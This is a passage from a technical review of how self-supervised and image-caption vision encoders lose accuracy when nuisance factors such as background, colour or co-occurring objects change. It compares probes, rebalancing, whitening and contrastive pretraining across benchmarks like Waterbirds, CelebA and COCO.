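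These tests use the version of ColoredMNIST from *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2024). It has ten classes, and 10% of the labels are random. In the training set, 77.5% of the zeros are red and 77.5% of the ones are green; in the test set, these two colours are swapped. A model that recognised every digit by its shape would score about 91%. Huang and colleagues obtained 88.4% on the training set and 12.7% on the test set with SimCLR.

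They also trained a contrastive model on images paired with idealised captions that stated the digit and its colour exactly, and it reached 82.1% on the test set. The comparison is hardly fair, because the captions contain the answer, but it shows how much room remains above 23.5%. Qiang and colleagues' figure for plain SimCLR is identical to the earlier one after rounding. If they copied it instead of retraining the baseline, part of the gain of almost eleven points could come from differences between the two implementations.

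MAE's gains are the most puzzling result, since they are about as large as SimCLR's on these two datasets. They may be evidence that batch composition matters for reconstruction in a way the theory does not describe. Qiang and colleagues did not check what $s$ contained in these tests, so the gains do not show that matching made the background independent of the anchor. Waterbirds would allow such a check because every image has a known background, so one could measure how often matched images share one.

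### What else could explain the gains

Most of the tests did not vary the nuisance in a controlled way. On ImageNet, matched batches raised SimCLR's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7% after 1,000 epochs, and a large fine-tuned MAE's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.4%. Qiang and colleagues count fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of the ImageNet labels as an out-of-distribution test, but the pretraining images also came from ImageNet, so the environment stays the same.

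Their tests with very few labels per class do use new classes, and some of the gains are large. For example, SimCLR's accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 51.1% to 62.9% with five classes and five labelled images per class. But new classes can still have the same relation between object and background as the old ones.

Theorem 3.4 does not predict better performance on ordinary data. When the environment stays the same in the two-clue example, the PID model has a higher loss than the model that uses colour. The ImageNet gains don't refute the theory, because a representation that is worse at finding the positive can be better at recognising objects. But the gains suggest that something besides protection against a changed environment may have contributed to them.

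Harder negatives may also explain the gains. When the images in a batch are similar, a contrastive model has more difficulty distinguishing the negatives from the positive, and Robinson and colleagues found that such negatives change which features an encoder represents well. To separate this effect from that of $s$, one could compare matched batches with batches of images that are similar in some other respect. Hard negatives cannot explain the gains of BYOL or MAE, because neither method uses negatives.

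Qiang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the gain from matched batches comes simply from reusing the VAE's features. A classifier on those features reached 35.4%. Starting SimCLR from the VAE's weights gave 68.7%, slightly less than the 70.2% of ordinary SimCLR, while matched batches gave 73.3%.

Several printed results appear to contain errors. In the PACS table, SimCLR's printed average is 80.7% without matching and 85.0% with it, but its four columns average 83.3% and 86.2%, which gives a gain of 2.9 points instead of 4.3. BYOL's printed averages do not match its columns either, and recalculating them from the columns gives a gain of 2.8 points instead of 4.7.

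In the test with 1% of the ImageNet labels after 200 passes, matched batches appear to lower BYOL's accuracy from 54.8% to 46.5% and raise the accuracy of MoCo, a contrastive method, from 43.8% to 57.4%. The method names are probably swapped in one set of results, since exchanging them there gives both methods a gain of about 2.6 points, similar to the other results. The direction of the effect is the same after both corrections, but the tables need checking before anyone relies on its exact size. The paper reports averages of five runs, but its tables for Waterbirds, ColoredMNIST, PACS and OfficeHome don't show how much the runs varied.

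No independent group seems to have published a replication of these experiments or a reply to the theory, but related work supports the narrower idea of keeping a nuisance constant within a batch. *Towards domain-invariant Self-Supervised Learning with Batch Styles Standardization* (2023) gives the images in a batch a common style instead of searching for images that already share one, and reports better accuracy on unseen domains for both contrastive and non-contrastive methods. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) changes how often training uses each image, because images whose nuisance agrees with their content otherwise dominate the loss. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Matton and colleagues, 2026) uses known domain labels to adjust the temperature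 of InfoNCE, so it doesn't need to infer the nuisance from the images.

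## How much accuracy is lost when the nuisance factor changes?

Measured losses in accuracy range from a few percentage points to more than 30, and the largest occur on artificially constructed images. Qiang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 19.2% for SimCLR on Waterbirds, far below chance, but part of this failure may come from the labelled images used to train the probe rather than from the encoder.

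### What a fair test needs

To test the encoder rather than the probe, researchers should pretrain the encoder on unlabelled data in which the nuisance factor is correlated with the content, such as photos of birds mostly on their usual backgrounds. They should then train the probe on a balanced set of labelled images, with as many waterbirds on land as on water, so that the background does not help it predict the label. The test images should also break the correlation.

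Even then, one group may score badly because its images are harder or because the encoder is poor in general. A second encoder would rule out these explanations:

$$\text{loss due to the correlation}=A(f_0)-A(f_\rho)$$

Here $f_\rho$ is the encoder pretrained on correlated data, $f_0$ is the same network pretrained on the same number of equally varied images without the correlation, and $A$ is worst-group accuracy measured with the same balanced probe. None of the studies below measured exactly this difference.

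Ordinary transfer scores do not isolate the effect of changing a nuisance factor. With linear probes trained on ImageNet, *DINOv3* reports gains over DINOv2 of about 10 points on ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, which varies the viewpoint, orientation and background of objects. Several attributes change at once in these test sets, and nobody controlled how they were related to the classes during pretraining. The gains could therefore come from less reliance on style and background or from better recognition in general.

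### Five datasets with a balanced probe

Hamidieh and colleagues come closest to the full design. They trained SimSiam from random weights on five datasets with correlated nuisance factors, froze the encoder, and trained a linear classifier on labelled images after removing images from the larger groups. The previous sections introduced four of the datasets. The fifth, Spurious CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs with added lines whose colour is correlated with the class. Their version of ColoredMNIST has two classes but no random labels, so a perfect score is possible. The table gives accuracies in per cent and includes their SimCLR results.

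| Dataset | Guessing | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | SimCLR, average | SimCLR, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50 | 81.9 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 76.7 |
| ColoredMNIST | 50 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| MetaShift | 50 | 55.8 | 42.3 | 55.1 | 45.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 10 | 75.1 | 43.4 | 69.3 | 36.5 |
| Waterbirds | 50 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 43.8 |

On Waterbirds, SimSiam's average and worst-group scores differ by only 2.4 points because the classifier was close to guessing in every group. Earlier measurements on the same kind of encoder showed that it represented the background well and the birds hardly at all. Learning the background may have kept the encoder from learning about the birds, but 4,795 training images may also be too few to learn about birds from scratch. MetaShift has a similar problem, since its average is only six points above guessing.

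Encoders pretrained on ImageNet did much better under a similar probe. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy was 79.3% on Waterbirds and 69.5% on MetaShift, and SimCLR's was 78.8% and 79.7%. These encoders were larger than the ResNet-18s that Hamidieh and colleagues trained on the two small datasets, and ImageNet contains many birds, cats and dogs. Much of the low accuracy in the table is therefore probably due to weak encoders rather than the correlation in the pretraining data.

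Spurious CIFAR-10 has the largest gap, 31.7 points for SimSiam, and its average accuracy is far above chance. However, some of its ten classes are harder than others, and dividing them by line colour creates many groups, so the lowest group accuracy would be well below the average even if the encoder ignored the lines.

Accuracy also depends on the probe's settings. On CelebA, a penalty on large weights raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%. This gain of 11.4 points is more than twice the gap between the average and the worst group in the table. For MetaShift, the paper reports 42.3% in its main results and 48.1% for the best probe in its comparison of penalties. A difference of a few points between encoders is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

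Hamidieh and colleagues also ran a test with unaltered training photographs from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes that models tend to recognise by their surroundings. They trained SimSiam on all the unlabelled images and the classifier on a subset chosen to balance the surroundings. The classifier's accuracy was 79.5% on ordinary test images and 53.5% after they covered the object's whole bounding box with a uniform colour, while guessing would give about 7%. The representation therefore contained a lot of information about the surroundings, and the classifier used it despite being trained on the balanced subset. Because the test removes the object and leaves its surroundings unchanged, it does not measure how much accuracy falls when the surroundings are misleading.

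### Removing the correlation before pretraining

If the correlation in the unlabelled data causes the low worst-group scores, removing it should raise them. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this in three ways, using group labels that are not normally available. They resampled the training images to match the group proportions of the validation set, discarded images from the large groups until all groups were the same size, or repeated images from the small groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy for SimSiam in per cent.

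| Dataset | Original data | Matched to validation set | Large groups reduced | Small groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| ColoredMNIST | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |

None of the three methods helped on all five datasets, and all three lowered accuracy on ColoredMNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10. The best result was on CelebA, where average accuracy rose by 4.4 points and worst-group accuracy by 4.1, so the encoder improved about as much overall as on the rare group.

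The rebalanced encoders resemble the comparison encoder $f_0$, but rebalancing changes more than the correlation. Reducing the large groups leaves fewer images, and repeating the small groups trains the network on the same few images many times. On Spurious CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.1% when the large groups were reduced and to 57.4% when the small groups were repeated. This general decline could hide any benefit of removing the correlation.

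The results nevertheless count against the idea that an encoder relies on the nuisance only because the groups are unequal in size. They fit better with the augmentation-graph model, in which the background can dominate even when the groups are equal. The Waterbirds and MetaShift results are weak evidence either way, because most of the changes are small and the encoders were poor to begin with.

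### Varying the strength of the correlation

In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the correlation instead of removing it. Their dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, has ten classes and ten kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost or high contrast. In the training data, a fixed share of each class's images has the corruption assigned to that class, and the rest have random corruptions. All test images have random corruptions. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent for four SSL methods, where guessing would give 10%.

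| Share with the class's own corruption | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images with a random corruption | 2,242 | 887 | 442 | 228 |
| SimCLR | 44.1 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 23.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8 | 37.7 | 30.4 | 22.1 |
| SimSiam | 21.2 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| DINO | 52.8 | 42.4 | 36.1 | 30.3 |

SimCLR's accuracy almost halved, although the number of training images hardly changed. Each time the number of exceptions halved, accuracy fell by roughly six to seven points. The correlation is strong even in the 95% setting, and the paper gives no result for uncorrelated data, so the full loss is unknown.

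The probe was trained on the same correlated images as the encoder, so these figures combine the probe's reliance on the corruption with the encoder's. In those images, 99.5% of the dogs had the same corruption, so using it would help the probe classify them. Other measurements suggest that the encoder relies on the corruption too. During SimCLR's training, the representations of an image's two views became similar sooner if the image had its class's usual corruption, even though training used no labels. Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference in speed in other SSL methods and in MAE on CelebA.

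They also found that more of the variance in the representations was concentrated in a few directions at 99.5% correlation than at 95%. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of largest variance, so it would be slow to use information stored in the others. But the two sets of representations came from different training images, and data with fewer combinations of class and corruption may have less varied representations anyway.

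The probe can account for much of the accuracy lost on CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Zhu and colleagues trained SimCLR and a probe on these proportions, and the probe recognised 88.7% of the blond women but only 37.2% of the blond men. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a probe on balanced data instead, and their SimCLR encoder scored at least 76.7% in every group, including blond men. Both studies used a ResNet-50. Their training settings differed, but the gap of almost 40 points for blond men probably comes mainly from the balance of the probe's labels.

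A second measure supports this reading. Given one blond and one non-blond man picked at random, the probe of Zhu and colleagues scores the blond man higher 95.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for women. The representation therefore separates hair colour almost as well in men as in women, and the probe misses most blond men largely because its threshold for "blond" is too high for them. Chest X-rays showed a similar but weaker pattern by age.

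### Changing the background behind an object

Encoders pretrained on large collections of photographs are much stronger than most of these, but nobody has labelled the nuisance factors in their training data, so researchers usually edit the test images instead. ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, has versions in which the object is pasted onto a background from another image. One version uses backgrounds from the same class, and another uses backgrounds from random images.

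*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) applies this test to three SSL methods of the time. One, SwAV, groups images into clusters and predicts the cluster of one view from another. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three encoders trained on about 92 million images with captions. Two are contrastive. One of these uses InfoNCE, and the other uses SigLIP's loss, which is computed separately for each image-caption pair. The third encoder, LeVLJEPA, predicts the caption's representation from the image's and vice versa, without negatives. Accuracies are in per cent.

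| Encoder | Original images | Background from same class | Random background | Difference between the two backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 92.7 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 11.1 |
| BYOL | 94.9 | 86.2 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| SwAV | 94.1 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
| InfoNCE with captions | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP with captions | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA with captions | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

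The last column is the best measure of reliance on the background. Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy even when that background comes from the same class, so the drop from the original images overstates that reliance. MoCo-v2 lost 22 points between original images and random backgrounds, but about half of that loss also occurred with backgrounds from the same class.

Kuhn and colleagues describe LeVLJEPA as less sensitive to background than both contrastive encoders, because its accuracy fell by 17.2 points from original images to random backgrounds, against 18.1 for SigLIP. But the accuracy difference between suitable and random backgrounds is slightly larger for LeVLJEPA than for SigLIP, so its advantage over SigLIP comes from losing less accuracy to the pasting itself, rather than from lower sensitivity to background.

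Longer training did not reliably reduce the difference. It fell from 11.1 to 10.0 points for MoCo-v2, but rose from 6.6 to 9.1 for BYOL and from 10.9 to 11.4 for SwAV. The 2026 encoders were trained on far more data and are no better on this measure, but they also learned from captions and their classifiers were trained differently.

The background alone is still a weak clue in ImageNet-9. When Ryali and colleagues replaced the object with more of the surrounding background, the three SSL models identified the class only 13% to 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This is much lower than the 53.5% on Hard ImageNet, whose classes have unusually informative backgrounds. The accuracy lost when the background changes therefore depends heavily on which classes a test includes.

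### Current encoders on birds and cars

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) controls for pasting more directly. Its 23,176 composite images keep each bird, its position and its size fixed and change only the background. Moving a bird from its usual type of background (land or water) to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, which covered several frozen image-caption encoders. Changing the type of background shifted the classifier's confidence 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as substituting another background of the same type. Since even a same-type substitution has a considerable effect, part of the apparent land-or-water effect comes from changing the background at all.

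Image-caption models can also be tested without a probe. They can classify a picture by comparing its representation with those of short descriptions, so no labelled training set can introduce a correlation. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model used this way scored 75.3% on average on Waterbirds and 47.2% in the worst group. The 28-point gap must come from the pretrained model or from the wording of the descriptions, where the word "waterbird" may itself suggest water.

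Accuracy can fall further when two nuisance factors change together, and a test that varies only one would miss this. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the background and a second object both tend to match the type of car. Overall accuracy was 83.9%, but accuracy on the worst group was 68.6% when groups were defined by background, 65.3% when they were defined by the second object, and 38.7% when they were defined by both.

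There is less evidence on encoders trained by filling in hidden parts of the input. DINOv2 is a partial example because its training includes masked-image modelling, according to *PictSure* (2025). When Rammohan and colleagues probed DINOv2 encoders on Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 16 points for the smallest encoder and 5 for the largest. For an encoder trained only to reconstruct pixels, the clearest figure is the 17.6% that Qiang and colleagues report for MAE's worst group, which is subject to the uncertainty about the probe described above.

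### Objects in unusual company

Other objects in a picture can be as informative as the background. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stranger Things* using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they ranked the others by how much more often than chance the two appear together. They then compared photographs with companions from the top fifth of this ranking to photographs with companions from the bottom fifth.

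A linear probe on frozen DINOv3 features had an F1 score of 71.8 when objects appeared with typical companions and 63.2 when they appeared with atypical ones. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. The photographs are unedited, so pasting cannot explain the 8.6-point loss, but photographs with odd combinations may be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects. The probe was also trained on COCO's usual combinations, so some of the loss may come from the probe rather than DINOv3.

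Gairola and colleagues therefore also generated 5,523 realistic scenes, some with combinations that never occur in COCO's training photographs. On these scenes, the same probe scored 63.5 with typical surroundings and 39.6 with atypical ones, averaged over scenes with zero to four companion objects. With four companion objects, the difference reached 37.2 points.

When the test was repeated with DINOv3 fine-tuned on COCO, the model scored 91.3 in typical scenes and 92.0 in atypical ones if the object appeared alone and only the background varied. With four companion objects, it scored 88.6 in typical scenes and 48.0 in atypical ones. The companions, not the background, caused the drop in these scenes.

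Poor image generation probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. In an earlier version of the benchmark, people named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. The adjusted DINOv3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0% on the same comparison.

### Constructed and natural images compared

The table sets the main differences side by side. They are in percentage points, or points of F1 for DINOv3.

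| Encoder and comparison | Test images | Labels for the classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam on CelebA, average and worst group | Photographs | Balanced | 4.4 |
| DINOv3 on COCO, typical and atypical companions | Photographs | Natural proportions | 8.6 |
| Six encoders on ImageNet-9, same-class and random background | Pasted photographs | Natural proportions | 6.6 to 12.1 |
| SimCLR on Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% and 99.5% correlation | Photographs with added corruption | Correlated | 21.1 |
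| DINOv3, typical and atypical generated scenes | Generated | Natural proportions | 23.9 |
| CLIP on Waterbirds, average and worst group | Pasted photographs | None | 28.1 |
| SimSiam on Spurious CIFAR-10, average and worst group | Photographs with added lines | Balanced | 31.7 |

The rows use different measures. A worst-group score is the lowest group result, while ImageNet-9 averages over classes and backgrounds, so the difference on ImageNet-9 would be smaller even for the same encoder. The two DINOv3 rows are easier to compare because they share an encoder, a probe and a measure. In those rows, the loss on generated scenes is almost three times the loss on photographs.

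Constructed images exaggerate the loss partly by design. They can give 99.5% of a class the same corruption or fill a scene with objects that never appear together. In ordinary photographs, a dog with an unlikely companion is often still in a garden or a living room, so some of the usual clues remain. Natural photographs may therefore understate the loss in a new environment where many clues change at once, as they do in UrbanCars.

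Across both groups of results, only Hamidieh and colleagues combined correlated pretraining data with a balanced probe. They note that their datasets are small by SSL standards, but they could not repeat the test on a large collection because such collections have no labels for the nuisance factors. The losses measured for encoders such as DINOv3 therefore reflect the encoder and the classifier together.

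## Is the encoder at fault, and would supervised training do better?

When a model mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, either the encoder has not represented the bird in a usable form, or it has represented both the bird and the water and the classifier on top relies on the water. Retraining the classifier on a better set of labelled images can fix only the second fault, because it cannot restore what the encoder left out. Experiments that separate the two faults often show that the representation contains information about the bird, even where an ordinary probe does badly.

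### Training a second probe on unfamiliar data

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, train two linear probes on the same frozen encoder. One learns from familiar data, in which the nuisance factor may predict the label. The other learns from a small labelled sample of the OOD data. Let $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ be the ordinary probe's accuracy on familiar and OOD data, and $A^*_{\text{out}}$ the second probe's accuracy on OOD data. The total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

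$$A_{\text{in}}-A_{\text{out}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{in}}-A^*_{\text{out}})}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}+\underbrace{(A^*_{\text{out}}-A_{\text{out}})}_{\text{linear head bias}}$$

If a linear probe trained on OOD data does well where the ordinary probe fails, the encoder has kept the content. If both fail, the content is missing or a linear probe cannot extract it. This test is only approximate, because a probe trained on OOD data also adapts to other peculiarities of those data.

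### Three ways of training, four datasets

Shi and colleagues compared three SSL methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), several autoencoders and a supervised network, all with the same augmentations. Two of their datasets have a planted nuisance factor that predicts the label perfectly during training. MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a plane. CdSprites contains simple shapes whose colour depends on the shape. In the OOD versions, the pairings are random.

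The other two datasets are real. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect cancer. FMoW contains satellite images from five continents, and the task is to name the type of infrastructure. The table gives worst-group accuracy for FMoW and average accuracy for the other datasets, all in per cent. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the differences that Shi and colleagues report.

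| Data and training method | Familiar data, ordinary probe | OOD data, ordinary probe | OOD data, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR photographs, SSL | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR photographs, autoencoders | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 |
| MNIST-CIFAR photographs, supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| CdSprites shapes, SSL | 100.0 | 33.4 | 82.7 |
| CdSprites shapes, autoencoders | 100.0 | 33.4 | 52.5 |
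| CdSprites shapes, supervised | 100.0 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17, SSL | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Camelyon17, autoencoders | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 |
| Camelyon17, supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| FMoW, SSL | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 |
| FMoW, autoencoders | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 |
| FMoW, supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

On the two artificial datasets, the ordinary probe scores at chance for all three training methods, so it shows no advantage for SSL. The second probe shows a large advantage, because the self-supervised encoders had learned to distinguish cars from planes, while the supervised encoder had learned almost nothing beyond the digit.

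Results on the real datasets are more mixed. SSL is 3 points ahead of supervised training on Camelyon17 and 6 points behind on FMoW. Shi and colleagues emphasise that SSL's shift sensitivity on FMoW is only 9.1 points, against 37.7 for supervised training. But the supervised network's accuracy had much further to fall, since it started at 73.3% and the self-supervised networks started at 38.7%. The supervised network was still the most accurate of the three on the unfamiliar images.

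Shi and colleagues controlled the strength of the correlation in real images by selecting training subsets in which the label depended on the hospital or the continent. With two hospitals and full correlation, for example, all the healthy tissue would come from one hospital and all the cancer from the other. The table gives the second probe's OOD accuracy.

| Training data | SSL | Autoencoders | Supervised |
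|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, original | 89.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 81.5 |
| Camelyon17, correlation 1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| FMoW, original | 29.6 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| FMoW, correlation 0.5 | 30.0 | 20.5 | 32.3 |
| FMoW, correlation 1 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

When moving from the original data to full correlation, supervised training lost 13 points on Camelyon17 and 10 on FMoW, while SSL lost 9 and 3. Selecting subsets also leaves fewer training images, which may account for some of each loss. At full correlation on Camelyon17, SimCLR scored 85.8% and BYOL 74.8%, slightly above the supervised network, whose results varied by about 6 points between runs. The choice of SSL method can therefore matter as much as the choice between SSL and supervised training.

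### The case for training without labels

If a digit and a photograph each determine the label, a supervised network can reach zero loss using the digit alone, and the loss then does not push it to learn about the photograph. An SSL loss contains no labels, so it cannot favour an attribute because that attribute predicts the label.

The number of bits involved strengthens this argument. A two-valued label carries one bit, and a two-valued nuisance factor can supply all of it. In the earlier example with 511 negatives, a contrastive model needs nine bits to pick out the positive. An encoder that kept only a two-valued attribute would still have a loss of $\ln(1+511/2)=5.55$, or 89% of the loss from random guessing. To reduce the loss much further, it would have to learn much more about the images.

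However, colour histograms and backgrounds can carry many more than nine bits. Training without labels therefore removes one source of shortcuts but leaves those that help to match views. Shi and colleagues argue that Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive learning because they did not allow for the probe's bias. The probe's bias cannot explain all the evidence for feature suppression. In the random-bit experiments of Chen, Luo and Li, the added bits were unrelated to the labels, so using them could not have made a probe more accurate, and the encoder itself had lost the information about the objects.

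The layout of the images may also matter. SimCLR's representation gave 85.8% accuracy on cars and planes in MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit is beside the photograph. When Zhang and colleagues stacked digits and photographs as separate channels, SimCLR's accuracy on the photographs fell to chance. A crop can separate a photograph from a digit beside it, but not from a digit that covers the same area.

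The advantage of SSL also depends on how strong the correlation is. On CdSprites with a colour-shape correlation of 0.5, supervised training did about as well as SSL, because fitting the images that broke the correlation required learning shape. Most real datasets contain such exceptions. In Waterbirds they make up 5% of the training images, which may be why several studies have found supervised features good enough once the classifier is retrained.

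### What pre-training leaves for the classifier to fix

Pre-training can also use unlabelled images from the new environment, if they are available. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on eight datasets in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023). They pre-trained a network with SwAV on images from a source environment and unlabelled images from a target environment, then trained it on the source labels.

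They combined contrastive pre-training with self-training, in which a classifier labels the target images and is then trained on those labels. Average accuracy on the target environments was 48.9% with source labels alone, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pre-training and 67.6% with both. When source and target were the same, adding self-training to contrastive pre-training raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

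Linear probes suggest why contrastive pre-training and self-training complement each other. Garg and colleagues trained one probe on target labels, to estimate the best accuracy the representation allows, and another on source labels. Contrastive pre-training raised the first probe's accuracy by about 14 points, so it improved the encoder. The source-trained probe was still considerably less accurate. Self-training narrowed this gap but hardly changed the best achievable accuracy.

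They explain the pattern with a simple model. Each input contains a content part and $d$ nuisance numbers. In the source, every nuisance number equals the label, which is 1 or −1. In the target, the nuisance numbers are independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The content shifts by $\gamma$ in the direction of the label in both environments. A classifier trained on source labels then has target accuracy

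$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erfc is the complementary error function. With their values of $\gamma=0.5$, $d=20$ and $\sigma=1$, this is 52%, barely above guessing. The classifier puts weight 0.5 on the content and $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ on the nuisance.

Self-training from this starting point fails because the guessed labels mostly reflect the nuisance, and training on them increases the nuisance's weight. It succeeds when the content is strong enough relative to the noise that most of the first guesses are right.

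Contrastive pre-training improves the starting point. The augmentations in the model multiply every number by a random factor between 0 and 1, treating content and nuisance alike. As in Van Assel and colleagues' joint-embedding model, training favours features that vary between images but little between views of the same image. The noisy nuisance in the target images is less stable across views, so the encoder amplifies the content relative to it. But the nuisance is steady in the source images, so the encoder keeps some of it, and a probe trained on source images uses it. The proof that the encoder amplifies the content requires the target noise to be large.

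This account depends on the target images, because nuisance and content are not correlated in them. When Garg and colleagues pre-trained on source images only and then applied self-training, average accuracy fell by about 5 points, to roughly the level of contrastive pre-training on source and target images without self-training.

This also helps explain why the two studies appear to disagree about FMoW. Garg and colleagues found that contrastive pre-training beat supervised training by 5 points, while Shi and colleagues found that it did 6 points worse. Shi and colleagues trained their encoders without OOD images and then kept them frozen, whereas Garg and colleagues pre-trained on target images and then fine-tuned the whole network. The metrics also differ, as one study reports average accuracy and the other worst-group accuracy.

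### Why a probe prefers directions with large variance

When an encoder represents both content and nuisance, the scale of each affects which one a probe uses. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses the widest-margin classifier, which logistic regression approaches when a linear boundary can separate the classes and the penalty on large weights is small.

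Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representation along its $k$-th principal component, and $v_k$ the weight a classifier gives to that component after rescaling it to variance 1. Among all classifiers that separate the training data by the required margin, the widest-margin classifier minimises

$$\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Suppose the background direction has variance 25 and the bird direction has variance 1. The background then needs only 1/25 of the squared weight to have the same influence on the prediction. The classifier can classify most images by their background and fit the exceptions using noise that happens to distinguish them. A fixed penalty on large weights also favours the background.

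Whitening removes the probe's preference for some directions over others. It computes the principal components of the probe's training data, divides each by its standard deviation, and then fits the usual probe. The quantity to minimise becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$, which weights all directions equally. Because this division would greatly amplify noise in directions with almost no variance, Holstege and colleagues first adjust the estimated variances. The method needs no group labels and does not change the encoder.

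They also prove what happens in a model with one content feature, one nuisance feature and more noise directions than training examples. The content feature is the label plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The nuisance feature is a second sign plus equally strong noise, multiplied by any scale, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that sign and the label. As the dataset grows, the weights after whitening, with the nuisance's scale taken out, approach

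$$\text{content: }\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}\qquad\text{nuisance: }\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}$$

| Noise $\sigma^2$ | Correlation $\rho$ | Weight on content | Weight on nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With clean features and some exceptions in the training data, whitening nearly eliminates the nuisance. With noisy features, the nuisance still has more than half the content's weight, because it helps predict the label. With almost no exceptions, the two weights are equal. The solution in the proof has the form of least-squares regression, which relied mainly on the non-causal variable in Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example. Whitening therefore corrects for scale but does not identify which feature is causal.

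On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on ResNet-50 features by 13.5 points. Standardising, which rescales each output separately and leaves the correlations between them, lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also improved results on CelebA. With BERT, a language model, it made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The nuisance factor in MultiNLI is the presence of negation words, which may not correspond to directions of large variance.

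Holstege and colleagues report similar results for an encoder pre-trained with DINO, although standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA. They fine-tuned both image encoders with labels from the biased datasets before fitting the probes, so the experiments do not measure the benefit for frozen self-supervised encoders.

### The same large encoder with different probes

The labelled data have a large effect on probes for web-scale encoders too. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* compares probes on frozen encoders from the image-caption models CLIP and SigLIP 2. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

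| Labelled images for the probe | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All birds on matching backgrounds | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| 95% on matching backgrounds | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Balanced groups | 91.3 | 92.2 |

All three rows use the same CLIP encoder, yet the scores differ by 67 points. The encoder represents the birds well enough for a linear classifier, and the failure in the first two rows comes from the probe's training data.

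Gairola and colleagues obtained a similar result for objects shown alongside things they rarely appear with. Using a probe on frozen DINOv3 features, they found a 23.9-point gap between typical and atypical generated scenes. Training the probe on images with extra objects pasted in reduced the gap to 6.0 points, so most of it can be closed without changing the encoder.

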